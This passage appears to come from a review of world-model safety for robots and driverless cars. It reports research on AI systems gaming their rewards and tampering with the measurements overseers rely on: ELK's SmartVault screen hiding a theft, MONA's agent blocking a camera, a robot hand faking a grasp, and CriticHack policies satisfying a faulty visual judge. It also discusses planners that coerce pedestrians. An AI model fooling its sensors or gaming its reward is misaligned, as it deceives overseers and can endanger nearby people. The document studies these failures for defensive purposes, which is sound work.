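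Newer models still have this problem. *HaWMPO* (2026) warns that robot policies trained on imagined rollouts may exploit the world model's biases instead of learning actions that work in reality. It cites an earlier system, WoVR, whose developers found that false rollouts turned the model's errors into misleading training signals. To counter this, HaWMPO lowers the reward for parts of a rollout where the prediction is badly wrong.

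### A limit on how bad the choice can be

In *Plausible Videos Can Lead to Poor Decisions*, Kim, Santacatterina and colleagues (2026) ask when a planner can rely on an imperfect model. Their method, CURE, is unrelated to the CureWM repair described earlier. They judge decisions by regret, the difference in value between the best available action and the one the planner chose.

Let $\mu(x,a)$ be the true expected value of action $a$ in scene $x$, and $\hat u(x,a)$ the value that the world model predicts. The planner follows a policy $\pi$, and $\pi^*$ is the ideal policy that always takes the best action $a^*$. The bound is

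$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi) \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\big\|\alpha_{\pi^*} - \alpha_\pi\big\| \;+\; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat u(x,a^*) - \hat u_\pi(x)\big].$$

The factor $\varepsilon$ is the typical size of the model's error about values, measured on cases like those in the training data. Before measuring it, Kim and colleagues subtract the average error across all actions in the same scene, because a model that overrates every action equally still ranks them correctly.

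The factor $\|\alpha_{\pi^*} - \alpha_\pi\|$ measures support. The weight $\alpha_\pi(x,a) = \pi(a \mid x)/\pi_b(a \mid x)$ compares how often the planner takes an action with how often the behaviour policy $\pi_b$ took it. Suppose the porters braked for distracted visitors 99% of the time and kept their speed 1% of the time. If braking is best but the planner always keeps its speed, the factor is

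$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{0.99} + \frac{1}{0.01}} \approx 10.$$

If the porters had taken each action half of the time, the factor would be 2 instead of 10. With values on a scale from 0 to 1 and an error $\varepsilon$ of 0.05, the product would then be 0.1, compared with 0.5 in the earlier case. The same average error allows five times as much regret when the recordings rarely contain the chosen action. If the porters had never kept their speed, the factor would be infinite and the bound would guarantee nothing.

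The last term is the predicted value that the planner gives up by not taking the best action. For a planner that always takes the action with the highest prediction, this term is never positive, so any regret must come from the model's errors. Kim and colleagues mainly use a planner that stays closer to recorded behaviour:

$$\pi_\beta(a \mid x) \propto \hat\pi_b(a \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\hat u(x,a)/\beta\big),$$

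where $\hat\pi_b$ is an estimate of the behaviour policy. A large $\beta$ makes the planner act much as the recorded people did, and a small one makes it follow the predictions. Staying close to the recordings can mean passing over an action with a better prediction, and the last term counts that cost.

The bound follows from splitting the regret into a predicted loss and an error in the comparison between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. Writing that error as an average over the recorded data introduces the weights $\alpha$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average of a product by the typical sizes of its two factors, so applying it here separates the model's error from the support.

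### From the bound to a certificate

Nobody can calculate the bound directly, because it contains the unknown best policy. Kim and colleagues therefore compare the planner with simpler rivals, each of which always takes the same action $b$:

$$\mathrm{Cert}_b = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat u_\pi(x) - \hat u(x,b)\big] - \hat\varepsilon\,\big\|\hat\alpha_b - \hat\alpha_\pi\big\|.$$

This is the planner's predicted advantage over the rival, minus an allowance for model error and poor support. The hats mark estimates from data. Suppose the model in the porter example predicts that keeping speed is better than braking by 0.3. The allowance is 0.5 with the 99-to-1 recordings, which gives −0.2, and 0.1 with evenly divided recordings, which gives 0.2. The method certifies a model when the result stays above a small negative tolerance, $-\tau$, for every $b$.

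A version for single decisions applies the same test to one scene. A decision that passes has a regret of at most $\tau$ compared with actions that the data cover reasonably well, but some rarely recorded action could still have been much better.

The most detailed experiment used a simulated robot that pushes blocks towards a target on a table. Kim and colleagues scaled regret so that the best available action scores 0 and a random action scores 1 on average. They also varied how often the recorded pusher departed from its default action, using rates of 25%, 5% and 0.5% of clips.

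About 22% of the decisions passed the certificate. Their average regret was 0.06, compared with 0.38 for the decisions that failed. Kim and colleagues also tried trusting the 22% of decisions whose videos had the highest peak signal-to-noise ratio, a measure of picture quality. Those decisions had a regret of 0.49, compared with 0.26 for the rest. When they compared whole models, the ordinary world model made more realistic videos than the one CURE selected, but its regret was 3.1 times as high.

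The certificate is stricter where data are scarcer. It passed 37% of decisions with the best data support, 25% with partial support and 4% with the poorest. A robot that acted only on certified decisions would need a fallback most of the time.

In the same experiment, raising the number of candidate actions from 16 to 128 lowered the ordinary model's regret from 0.45 to 0.30 with partial support, but left it about the same (0.75 and 0.77) with the poorest support. New recordings helped when support was poorest. Adding 300 clips of the missing actions reduced regret from 0.73 to 0.29. The same number of clips from the original pusher reduced it only to 0.38, as did clips of the actions the model was most uncertain about.

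The certificate depends on the action and the outcome having no hidden common cause. Kim and colleagues could ensure this in their simulations because they controlled the recorded behaviour, but footage of hospital porters would not satisfy it. The certificate also depends on the scenes encountered in use resembling the training scenes, and on accurate estimates of the model's error and of the behaviour policy. Each decision is a single action that lasts for the whole video, so the guarantee does not cover a robot that keeps replanning while people respond to it.

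The evidence is also less direct outside simulation. Real robot video records only the actions the robot took, so a separate model scored the outcomes of the others. The method did work with CogVideoX-2B, a much larger pretrained video generator, where certified decisions had a regret of 0.016 and the rest had a regret of 0.245. None of the tests involved people.

Finally, the method calculates an outcome's value from the video of it. If the video shows a block on the target, the action counts as a success. The certificate can therefore indicate whether the planner will get a video that scores well, but not whether the video shows what really happened.

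### When the picture is right and the outcome is wrong

A robot can act badly even when its model predicts outcomes correctly. *GreenWAM* (2026), which describes a world-action model for robots, reviews 20 failures in familiar scenes. In 19 of them, the model correctly predicted what its actions would do, such as dropping an object beside its target, and the robot carried out those actions anyway. A planner that compared outcomes might have rejected them, but such comparisons help only if the planner's objective ranks good outcomes above bad ones.

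Suppose the hospital robot's penalty rises whenever its predicted camera view shows a person close by. The robot can lower the penalty by slowing down for the woman with the phone or by turning its camera to the wall. The model correctly predicts that turning the camera will show an empty wall, and the objective does not rank this below slowing down. The robot can choose to turn the camera without intending to deceive anyone, because the search only looks for an action with a low penalty.

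*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a more elaborate case. A building called the SmartVault guards a diamond with machinery too complicated for its owner to operate, so an AI system operates it. One model takes the camera footage so far and a candidate sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People rate predicted footage, another model learns to predict their ratings, and a search picks the actions whose predicted footage should get the best rating.

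Some sequences of actions stop a thief from taking the diamond. Others let the thief take it and leave a screen in front of the camera that shows the diamond still on its pedestal. The two outcomes look the same on camera, so they get the same rating.

More cameras make such a trick harder. Christiano and colleagues favour using many independent sensors but do not want to depend on them, because a capable enough search may find a plan that fools every sensor at once. They also consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from its own security system.

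To predict what a camera will show after someone covers the lens, a predictor has to take the covering into account. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues more generally that a good predictor of camera images must model the camera and much of the world outside its view, because anything out there might affect the camera later. The predictor's latent state should therefore contain information about the tampering. Researchers working on "eliciting latent knowledge" look for a way to get a truthful account of that information from the predictor.

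### Two reporters that pass the same training

The obvious method is to train a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply correct answers for simple cases, where they understand the actions and can easily spot any tampering. Researchers hope the reporter will also answer correctly in cases too complicated for people to check.

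Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator converts the predictor's information into terms that people use. If the predictor represents what occupies each point in space, for instance, the translator would find the diamond's coordinates and report whether they lie inside the vault. The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and the list of actions. If a screen hides the theft too well for a person to notice, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

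On simple cases, the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers and have the same training loss. But human labelling mistakes make training favour the simulator, which is the wrong one of the two. If people label 10,000 examples and get 100 wrong, a perfect direct translator disagrees with those 100 labels, while a perfect human simulator reproduces them.

This argument shows that the method can fail, not that it usually will. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails. Their example assumes that the predictor uses a tidy network of linked variables. Real neural networks are messier, and they expect this to make honest reporting harder, if anything. But a direct translator might be the simpler option for a network to learn, since the predictor has already inferred what is happening.

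The Alignment Research Center later ran a prize contest for solutions. One proposal in its *ELK prize results* uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator must give the same answer for both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. However, a reporter could also earn that reward by responding to some other difference between the two worlds, such as whether a door is open.

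The approach also requires the predictor to have the information, since no reporter can recover a fact that the model has dropped. *Tracking Is Not Permanence* (2026) examined what several video models retain about hidden objects, including the original V-JEPA 2 and a Cosmos model. In a test with coins edited into video of real hands, the encoder lost the coin once the hand closed. That test had only eight events in one part and four in the other, and the study left out models with an explicit memory. A model that loses track of hidden objects would also have trouble planning an elaborate theft behind a screen.

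### Experiments on measurement tampering

In *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*, Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) at Redwood Research define measurement tampering as manipulating several measurements to create the illusion of a good result. They built four text datasets and tested whether language models could learn to detect it.

In the best-known collection, each example is a short computer program. The vault is a list that at first contains an object called "Diamond". Instructions from a robber and a protector then change the list, and three measurements check how shiny the contents are, how hard they are, and whether the printed description mentions a diamond. In one example, the robber removes the diamond and a hard rock remains. Because other instructions have altered the vault to report the right shine and print the word "Diamond", all three measurements are still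 positive.

The training data had a trusted part, where all the measurements were reliable, and an untrusted part, which included tampering but had no labels showing where. A language model first learned to predict the measurements, including the false ones. The researchers then looked for ways to make it distinguish real successes from fake ones without any correct answers for the untrusted part.

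One method used failed tampering. If two sensors report a diamond and the third does not, something has probably interfered with them. Roger and colleagues trained a probe to recognise the internal signs of such disagreements, then applied it to examples where all the measurements agreed.

| Collection | What the measurements check | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diamond programs | Whether a simulated vault still holds its diamond | Four methods clearly beat the simple ones |
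| Stories written by GPT-4 | Whether an AI in the story really earned a profit | The disagreement probe did best, but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | Whether a text met a stated condition | The disagreement probe beat the simple methods by a clear margin |
| Program correctness | Whether a program is right, or only passes its tests | No method gave a significant improvement |

Roger and colleagues contradict themselves about the diamond results. Their summary table shows four methods coming close to a detector trained with the correct answers, but they write in the text that none did. On the stories, some simple methods did worse than guessing, so what they had learned from the trusted examples made their predictions on the tampered ones worse.

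These experiments tested only whether tampering could be detected. The researchers wrote the tampering instructions themselves or had GPT-4 write stories about tampering, so no system learned to tamper to earn a reward. They call the diamond dataset the least realistic of the four, and none of the four involved a camera or a robot.

According to *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), Mallen and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared. The correct answer could often still be recovered with probes in the middle layers. This supports the idea that a network can contain information its output contradicts. However, the researchers could check the probes against known answers, and nobody would have such answers for tampering that can't be detected.

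An experiment in *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the original worry. It placed an agent on a small grid with two boxes and a hole. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step. A simulated camera monitors the hole and ends the game when it detects a box falling in, so the designers expect one box per game. But the agent can block the camera with one box, push the other into the hole undetected, and then push in the first. The second point is worth more than the penalty for the extra steps if there are fewer than 100 of them.

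Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera. They calculated their plans from the grid's exact rules, so prediction error played no part. Agents that considered only the next step did not learn to block it. To make such short-sighted agents useful, Farquhar and colleagues added a reward for steps that an overseer judges helpful for the rest of the task. In the grid, that judgement came from a policy known to behave well, which most developers don't have. The method also doesn't prevent tampering that takes only one action, such as turning a camera to the wall.

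### Has this happened with physical robots?

The closest evidence from a physical robot concerns a flawed reward model. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained policies in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Some policies got their reward from Robometer, a model that estimates from camera images whether the robot has followed its instruction. Others got it from the simulator's record of the drawers. The researchers then ran the policies on a real robot arm, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

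| Policy | Opened the right drawer | Opened a wrong drawer and failed |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Reward from camera images | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Reward from the simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Reward from corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Wrong-drawer failures were nearly three times as common after training on camera images as after training on the simulator's record, a difference of 14.2 percentage points (95% interval about 4 to 25). The success rate also rose, so a developer who tracked only that rate would have seen an improvement.

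The cause resembles the arithmetic at the start of this section, except that this error was systematic. In simulation, before training, Robometer's scores averaged 0.64 for successes, 0.61 for wrong-drawer failures and 0.32 for all attempts. Training makes any behaviour that scores above the average more common, so opening the right drawer and opening a wrong one both increased. In the corrected version, the simulator returned the other drawers to their original positions before Robometer scored the images, which removed the credit for opening them.

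The images accurately showed the wrong drawer open, and Robometer misjudged them, so this was not camera tampering. The policies learned in an ordinary physics simulator rather than a learned world model. The experiment shows that a policy can learn to satisfy a faulty visual judge in simulation and then repeat the behaviour on a physical machine.

An older case, from a simulation, looks more like deception. In OpenAI's 2017 work on learning from human feedback, a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object.

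No published experiment appears to show a physical robot learning to cover or alter its own camera because this improves a predicted score. One reason may be that current planners have little opportunity to find such a plan. V-JEPA 2's planner looks for actions whose predicted result resembles a photograph of the goal, so a copy of that photograph in front of the lens might satisfy it. But the planner considers only one short movement at a time, so it cannot find a plan that takes several steps. A mobile robot with a camera on its head, however, could lose sight of a person in a single step by turning away.

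## What changes when people react to the machine?

Turning a camera to the wall changes only the picture, but most of what a robot does near people also changes how they behave, because they adjust to what they expect it to do next.

The porters in the hospital footage usually brake for a distracted visitor, but a porter may be in a hurry or looking the other way, so visitors keep clear of a moving trolley. A robot that brakes every time gives visitors less reason to keep clear, but a model trained on the footage will still predict that they keep clear.

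This problem would remain even if the recordings had no hidden common cause and good support for every action. What a visitor does depends on the history $h_t$, the robot's action $a_t$, and her expectation $e$ of how the machine generally behaves:

$$p(o_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, e).$$

In the recordings, $e$ is always an expectation about porters. Developers cannot measure the effect of $e$ by resetting the scene and trying a few unusual actions, because people's expectations barely change after one strange encounter, though they might change after a year of daily encounters.

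### A pedestrian's calculation

Suppose a pedestrian gains 1 by crossing before an approaching car, loses 100 if it hits her, and gets 0 by waiting. If the car fails to yield with probability $p$, crossing is worth on average

$$(1-p)\cdot 1 - p\cdot 100 = 1 - 101p.$$

Crossing pays only if $p$ is below 1 in 101, or just under 1%.

Suppose a pedestrian values crossing at 1 if the car yields and −100 if it doesn't, and values waiting at 0. If human drivers fail to yield once in 50 times, crossing is worth −1.02 on average, so she waits. If a driverless car fails to yield once in 10,000 times, crossing is worth 0.99, so she steps out. Recordings of human traffic would show her waiting every time. A planner that uses a model trained on those recordings may keep the car's speed because the model predicts that she will wait, while she steps out because she expects the car to brake.

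If everyone had these values, lowering $p$ from 1.1% to 0.9% would make every pedestrian switch from waiting to crossing. Real pedestrians have different values, so the number who cross would rise more gradually as cars improve. For example, someone who rates the harm of a collision at 1,000 crosses only if $p$ is below 1 in 1,001.

*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses game theory to analyse encounters between pedestrians and cars. It compares them to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Pedestrians usually give way today, even when they have the right of way, because the driver might be drunk or distracted. If cars always braked, people could cross wherever the cars could see them in time to stop.

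Millard-Ball's own summary, *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), extends the argument to predict how whole cities might change. Cyclists could ride in the middle of the lane, and driverless cars could cut in front of one another because the other car would brake. Driving through a dense centre might become so slow that people walk or cycle instead. Cities could respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or they could give more of the street to pedestrians.

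The calculation also leaves out fines and disapproval. Şahin, Hemesath and Boll (2022), in *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, give a similar example in which crossing is worthwhile only if the car yields more than 99.8% of the time, but they consider it too narrow to describe real behaviour. They add a term for punishment, equal to its severity multiplied by its probability. In the example above, a one-in-ten chance of a fine worth 20 would reduce the value of stepping in front of the driverless car from 0.99 to −1.01, and the pedestrian would wait again.

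### What people do around driverless cars

Şahin and colleagues tested the argument with 36 people who delivered pizzas in virtual reality and earned a small reward for crossing a busy road. They could jaywalk through a gap in traffic or wait. Participants jaywalked more often when the next vehicle was automated. In a second part, they could signal a human driver to stop, which worked half the time. From both parts, Şahin and colleagues conclude that the difference came largely from the lower risk of a crash rather than the automation itself. Traffic rules and enforcement reduced jaywalking in front of both kinds of vehicle.

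People also seem to adapt with practice. In *Over time and under pressure*, another virtual reality study, 30 pedestrians started crossing 31% earlier after repeated encounters with automated vehicles. *Pedestrians' Crossing Decisions While Interacting with Automated Vehicles* describes an experiment with a real vehicle on a controlled site, where 21 participants pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. Over three sessions, they came to feel safer close to a yielding vehicle. However, pressing a button or crossing in virtual reality carries no risk, and neither does answering a survey. *Wait or cross?* (2026) cites a survey in which 493 people in Australia reported a stronger intention to cross in risky situations in front of automated vehicles than in front of human drivers.

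*Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) found that drivers on public roads left less space when they changed lanes in front of Waymo cars than in front of human-driven ones. The study searched 25,906 nine-second scenes from Waymo's public dataset and found 706 lane changes in front of the Waymo car that made the recording and 3,172 in front of a nearby human-driven car. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo cars and 9.57 metres in front of the others. Among cases at similar speeds, the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 metres.

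Some drivers may be exploiting a car they know will give way. Others may have judged, perhaps correctly, that it brakes more reliably. Waymo's cars do crash less often per mile than human drivers, by 68% according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo cars, at 9.1% against 14.4%, so drivers were not generally reckless around them.

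The two-metre difference is also provisional. Waymo's cars keep a longer distance from the vehicle ahead, which may affect who cuts in and how closely. The human-driven cars in the comparison were up to 75 metres away and may have been in different traffic. The measurements are also inconsistent. For the Waymo cars, the median of the smallest distance during the lane change is 12.10 metres, which is larger than the median gap at the start. This is impossible if both follow the definitions that Alhuraish and colleagues give.

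Other field evidence shows pedestrians acting cautiously. In 2015, Stanford researchers hid a driver inside a car-seat costume and drove a car labelled as autonomous around the campus (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016, *Ghost Driver*). Of 30 people interviewed afterwards, 26 believed the car was driving itself. Of the 67 people on video, only two walked around the car to avoid passing in front of it, both on a day when the driver deliberately restarted after stopping. The rest crossed much as usual. But pedestrians had the right of way at the crossing, so the study could not show whether people would step out where they would normally wait. Most had also probably never seen such a car before.

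For *It's just another car driving* (2025), Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues interviewed 52 people who regularly encountered driverless cars in American cities. The most common responses included being more careful, letting the car go first, and waving or staring at it. Some people described cutting the cars off, slowing them down or crossing recklessly in front of them. These self-reports show that caution and exploitation both occur, but not how often. A planner also can't be designed on the assumption that everyone has adapted in the same direction, since the next pedestrian may be a resident who trusts the car or a visitor who has never seen one.

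### The robot that freezes

Two visitors are walking side by side down the middle of a corridor 2.4 metres wide, leaving 60 centimetres on each side. The robot needs 80. If its model predicts the visitors' paths as if the robot weren't there, the planner finds no way through and the robot stops. But if the robot had kept to one side and approached slowly, the visitors would have moved over 20 centimetres, enough to let it pass.

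In *Unfreezing the Robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) describe the freezing robot problem, in which a crowd becomes so complex that the planner judges every path forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours. They argue that the problem has little to do with the quality of each individual prediction, or with uncertainty, which grows the further ahead the planner predicts until the predictions fill the corridor. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) explains that even a planner that knew everyone's exact path would choose highly evasive movements if it did not expect people to make room.

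Trautman, Ma and colleagues (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, modeled how people and a robot cooperate to avoid colliding, and studied navigation in 488 runs through dense crowds. They concluded that a robot needs a model of this cooperation to move through such crowds safely and efficiently.

A world model trained on hospital video has an advantage here, because it predicts the whole scene and the footage shows people making room for trolleys. But porters were pushing those trolleys, and people could see their faces and ask them to wait. If the model expects people to cooperate with a robot in the same way, the planner may keep the robot moving towards a woman who hasn't looked up from her phone. If the model expects too little cooperation, the robot may stop in front of a bed that staff are rushing to surgery.

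Stopping can also confuse people. *Walking with Robots* (2026) reviews earlier video studies of self-driving cars that halted for no apparent reason, or seemed to wait for another car and then started at the same moment as that car. In the Stanford experiment, a similar false start made some pedestrians stop halfway and look for a driver.

Studies of robots on pavements and in stations also describe people adjusting to the machine. In one study cited in *Walking with Robots*, people noticed a robot and stepped out of its way. *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By* (2026), a study of delivery robots in crowded streets, cites observations that people react in varied and sometimes subtle ways, and notes that tests of whether people comply with such robots took place in controlled environments. If pedestrians do most of the dodging, the robot's logs will repeatedly show a clear path. A model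 trained on those logs can learn that driving straight ahead is safe without learning that this depends on people being able to move out of the way.

None of these studies took place in a home. The same few people would see a household robot every day and could learn how it behaves much faster than passers-by in a street. But a toddler or someone with dementia might not adapt at all.

### Planning to change what people do

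A planner that includes people's reactions can also use them. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, designed a car that chooses its plan $u_R$ by predicting how a human driver will respond:

$$\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x_0, u_R, u_H^*(x_0,u_R)\big), \qquad u_H^*(x_0,u_R) \approx \arg\max_{u_H} R_H(x_0,u_R,u_H).$$

Here $x_0$ is the traffic situation, $R_R$ is the car's reward, and $R_H$ is an estimate of the driver's reward. The second expression predicts that the driver will choose the response $u_H^*$ that suits her best, given the car's plan.

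A self-driving car merges behind another driver if it treats her as a moving obstacle, but merges ahead of her if it predicts that she will brake in response. Sadigh and colleagues also gave the car goals for the driver's behaviour. It blocked two lanes to get her into a third, and backed up slightly at an intersection to get her to go first. The optimisation produced these manoeuvres without anyone programming them. A user study suggests that such a car can change drivers' behaviour as intended.

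The method depends on the driver responding as predicted. A driver who is looking at her phone may not brake for a car that merges ahead of her. In a companion paper from the same year, Sadigh and colleagues therefore reward the car for learning about the driver as well:

$$r = H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1}) + \lambda\, r_{\text{goal}},$$

where $b_t$ is the car's current belief about her, $H$ is its uncertainty, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the driving goal. A car might, for instance, edge towards her lane to see whether she reacts. Recordings rarely contain such experiments, so the information is valuable, but the driver has not agreed to take part.

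A planner can start forcing people out of its way without being specially designed to. Suppose the hospital robot receives a penalty of 1 for each second of delay and 1,000 for a collision. Its model correctly predicts that the woman will jump aside in 99.9% of cases if the robot keeps coming. Driving on then has an expected penalty of 1, while stopping for four seconds has a penalty of 4, so the planner chooses to drive at her. The objective counts the collision but not the fright or the effort of getting out of the way, which could cause someone on crutches to fall.

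*Planning for cars that coordinate with people* (Sadigh, Landolfi and colleagues, 2018) presents influence as an opportunity for coordination, and traffic does depend on such influence. Drivers edge forward to show that they want to merge, and pedestrians put a foot on the road. Such a signal is ordinary coordination if it honestly shows what someone intends and the other person can refuse without losing much. Backing up at an intersection fits this description, because it gives the other driver a chance to go first, which they can decline.

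Influence becomes coercive when it works by making refusal dangerous or burdensome. When a car merges with plenty of room, the driver behind needs to adjust only slightly, but merging so close that she must brake hard or crash takes the decision away from her. Blocking two lanes falls somewhere between these cases, and how coercive it is depends on whether she needed one of them. Manipulation works through a false belief or a weakness instead. A delivery robot that played an ambulance siren to clear the pavement would be manipulating people, even if they moved only a step and nobody got hurt. One useful test for manipulation is whether the tactic would still work if people knew what the robot was doing and why.

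The distinction matters for proposals to stop people from exploiting cautious machines. Şahin and colleagues cite one in which cars would mildly invade pedestrians' space without creating a severe crash risk. In the crossing example, if stepping out led to an unpleasant experience worth −3 half of the time, crossing would lose its appeal even with $p$ close to zero. This would be coercion, since it works by making the unwanted choice unpleasant. A fine works the same way, but it comes with a public law and a right of appeal, whereas a company would decide by itself how threatening its car should be. Alhuraish and colleagues raise the related question, for regulators, of whether driverless cars should vary their behaviour a little so that people cannot exploit it. That would also make the cars harder to trust for pedestrians who aren't exploiting them.

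*Socially Adaptive Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) takes a gentler approach to intersections where it is unclear who should go first. Its algorithm uses data on how human drivers yield to each other there, and is meant to let the car reciprocate.

### Retraining on behaviour that the machine has changed

Developers can update a model with recordings from the machine's own operation, which show how people react to it. But the new model leads to different driving, and people may adapt again. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyse this cycle mathematically. A prediction is performative if acting on it changes the thing that it predicts. Let $\theta_t$ be the current model and $D(\theta_t)$ the distribution of data that arises while it is in use. Retraining then gives

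$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big],$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. A model is stable if retraining on the data it gives rise to produces the same model again.

Suppose 10% of pedestrians at a crossing step out in front of human drivers, and a driverless car's model starts with that figure. The more often the model predicts that people will step out, the more often the car slows down, and the more people learn to step out. Let $m$ be the predicted share, and suppose the true share becomes $0.1 + km$, up to 100%, where $k$ is how strongly the prediction affects pedestrians' behavior. Each retraining sets $m$ to the true share that resulted from using the previous model.

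| Retrainings | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted share, weak reaction ($k=0.5$) | 10% | 15% | 17.5% | 18.8% | 19.4% | 19.7% |
| Predicted share, strong reaction ($k=1.2$) | 10% | 22% | 36.4% | 53.7% | 74.4% | 99.3% |

With the weak reaction, the predictions settle at 20% and are then correct, but with the strong one, each update is further out of date than the last until nearly everyone steps out. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ limits how much the data shift when the model changes, $\gamma$ measures the curvature of the loss, and $\beta$ limits how fast the slope of the loss changes. For squared error in this example, the condition is $k < 1$.

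The pedestrians with identical values do not meet this condition, because they all switch at 1 in 101. Two outcomes are then stable. If the model predicts that people will wait, the car keeps going and they wait. If it predicts that they will cross, the car stops and they cross. Both predictions are correct, so prediction error gives developers no reason to prefer the outcome in which pedestrians can use the crossing.

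Something like the first case may already occur. Planetizen's *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians* describes how a reporter named Fowler stepped onto a marked crossing as Waymos approached and waited to see whether they would stop. In one week he recorded more than a dozen that did not. Waymo told him that its software tries to predict whether a pedestrian will cross. If the software took his waiting as a sign that he wouldn't, the car's failure to stop helped make that prediction come true. One reporter's test gives no failure rate, and it doesn't show that Waymo retrains on such encounters. It does show that Waymo's cars, unlike Millard-Ball's, don't currently always yield to pedestrians.

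Another worry is that training might reward a system for making people easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies changes that a learning system causes in the data it receives. Training a learner only to fit its current data does not reward it for causing such changes. In the paper's simple simulations, they could be rewarded when an outer process compared several learners over time and copied the more successful ones, because some had succeeded by altering their later inputs.

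A fleet could reproduce this pattern without anyone intending it. Suppose a company runs ten versions of its driving software in ten cities for a year and keeps the one with the fewest prediction errors. A version that drives aggressively may make the fewest errors because pedestrians in its city have learned to stay on the kerb, where they are easier to predict. Krueger and colleagues propose moving learners between environments so that none benefits from the changes it has caused. For the fleet, this would mean rotating the versions among the cities. Rotation would not help if all ten versions had led people to form the same habit.

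These feedback effects are still mostly predictions. The cut-in study compares how drivers behaved around two kinds of car, but it didn't follow the same drivers over time or test what happens when developers retrain on the recordings. It does show that such data already mix reactions to both kinds of car. Of the 3,878 lane changes that Alhuraish and colleagues found, 18% were in front of the Waymo. A model that doesn't distinguish these from the rest will predict gaps between the two medians, which are too large for a planner in a Waymo and too small for a simulation of human traffic. Alhuraish and colleagues recommend that planners allow at least two metres of extra room, but a longer gap ahead of the car may lead more drivers to cut in.

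The software's behaviour changes as well. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that Waymo's cars now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck. People used to the more timid version have to learn again what to expect, and recordings of how they treated it become a less reliable guide to how they will act. Wang and colleagues treat feedback and updating as a separate stage of world-model safety because errors can persist through them. Developers could at least label each recording with the software version that was driving and keep collecting data in places where the machines don't operate, though such places will become harder to find as fleets grow.

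## How can a machine be kept safe when its predictions may be wrong?

Some of a world model's predictions will be wrong when a robot acts on them, however often developers retrain the model. Developers can place several checks between a proposed action and the robot's motors. The hospital robot's planner could give a lower score to actions whose predicted outcomes are uncertain. A safety filter could then replace the chosen action if it seemed likely to lead to harm, and limits on speed and force would apply to the final command. As a last resort, the robot could stop or a person could take over. The checks nearest the planner are the most flexible, but they also depend most on the world model.

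### Marking down uncertain actions

A common way to estimate a model's uncertainty is to train several versions of it on the same data, each from a different random starting point. Developers call these versions an ensemble. Their predictions usually agree where data are plentiful and drift apart where data are scarce. MOPO, a 2020 method for learning from stored recordings, takes an uncertainty measure $u$ from an ensemble and subtracts it from the predicted reward $r$:

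$$\tilde r(z,a) = r(z,a) - \lambda\,u(z,a).$$

Suppose the model predicts a reward of 10 for keeping speed towards the woman with the phone and 8 for braking, and $u$ is 0.9 for keeping speed and 0.1 for braking. If $\lambda$ is 1, keeping speed scores higher, at 9.1 to 7.9, but if $\lambda$ is 5, braking scores higher, at 7.5 to 5.5. The recordings don't determine the right $\lambda$, and the lowered score is a cautious estimate only if $\lambda u$ is at least as large as the model's real error.

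*Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (Parmar, 2026) contrasts MOPO with two related methods. MOReL divides situations into known and unknown and heavily penalises crossing from known to unknown. COMBO lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar behaviour without measuring uncertainty, because its developers, as Wang and colleagues note, found settings in which explicit uncertainty estimates were unreliable enough to hurt performance. The planning certificate described earlier makes a similar deduction for model error and poor support.

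An ensemble has to separate two kinds of uncertainty. The woman may step left or right, and if every version of the model gives each side 50%, more data would not help. If half the versions are sure she will go left and half are sure she will go right, the pooled forecast is again 50–50, but this time the models lack knowledge. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, isolate the second kind by subtracting the average uncertainty of the $K$ individual forecasts $p_k$ from the uncertainty of the pooled one:

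$$u = H\Big(\tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\Big) - \tfrac{1}{K}\sum_k H(p_k),$$

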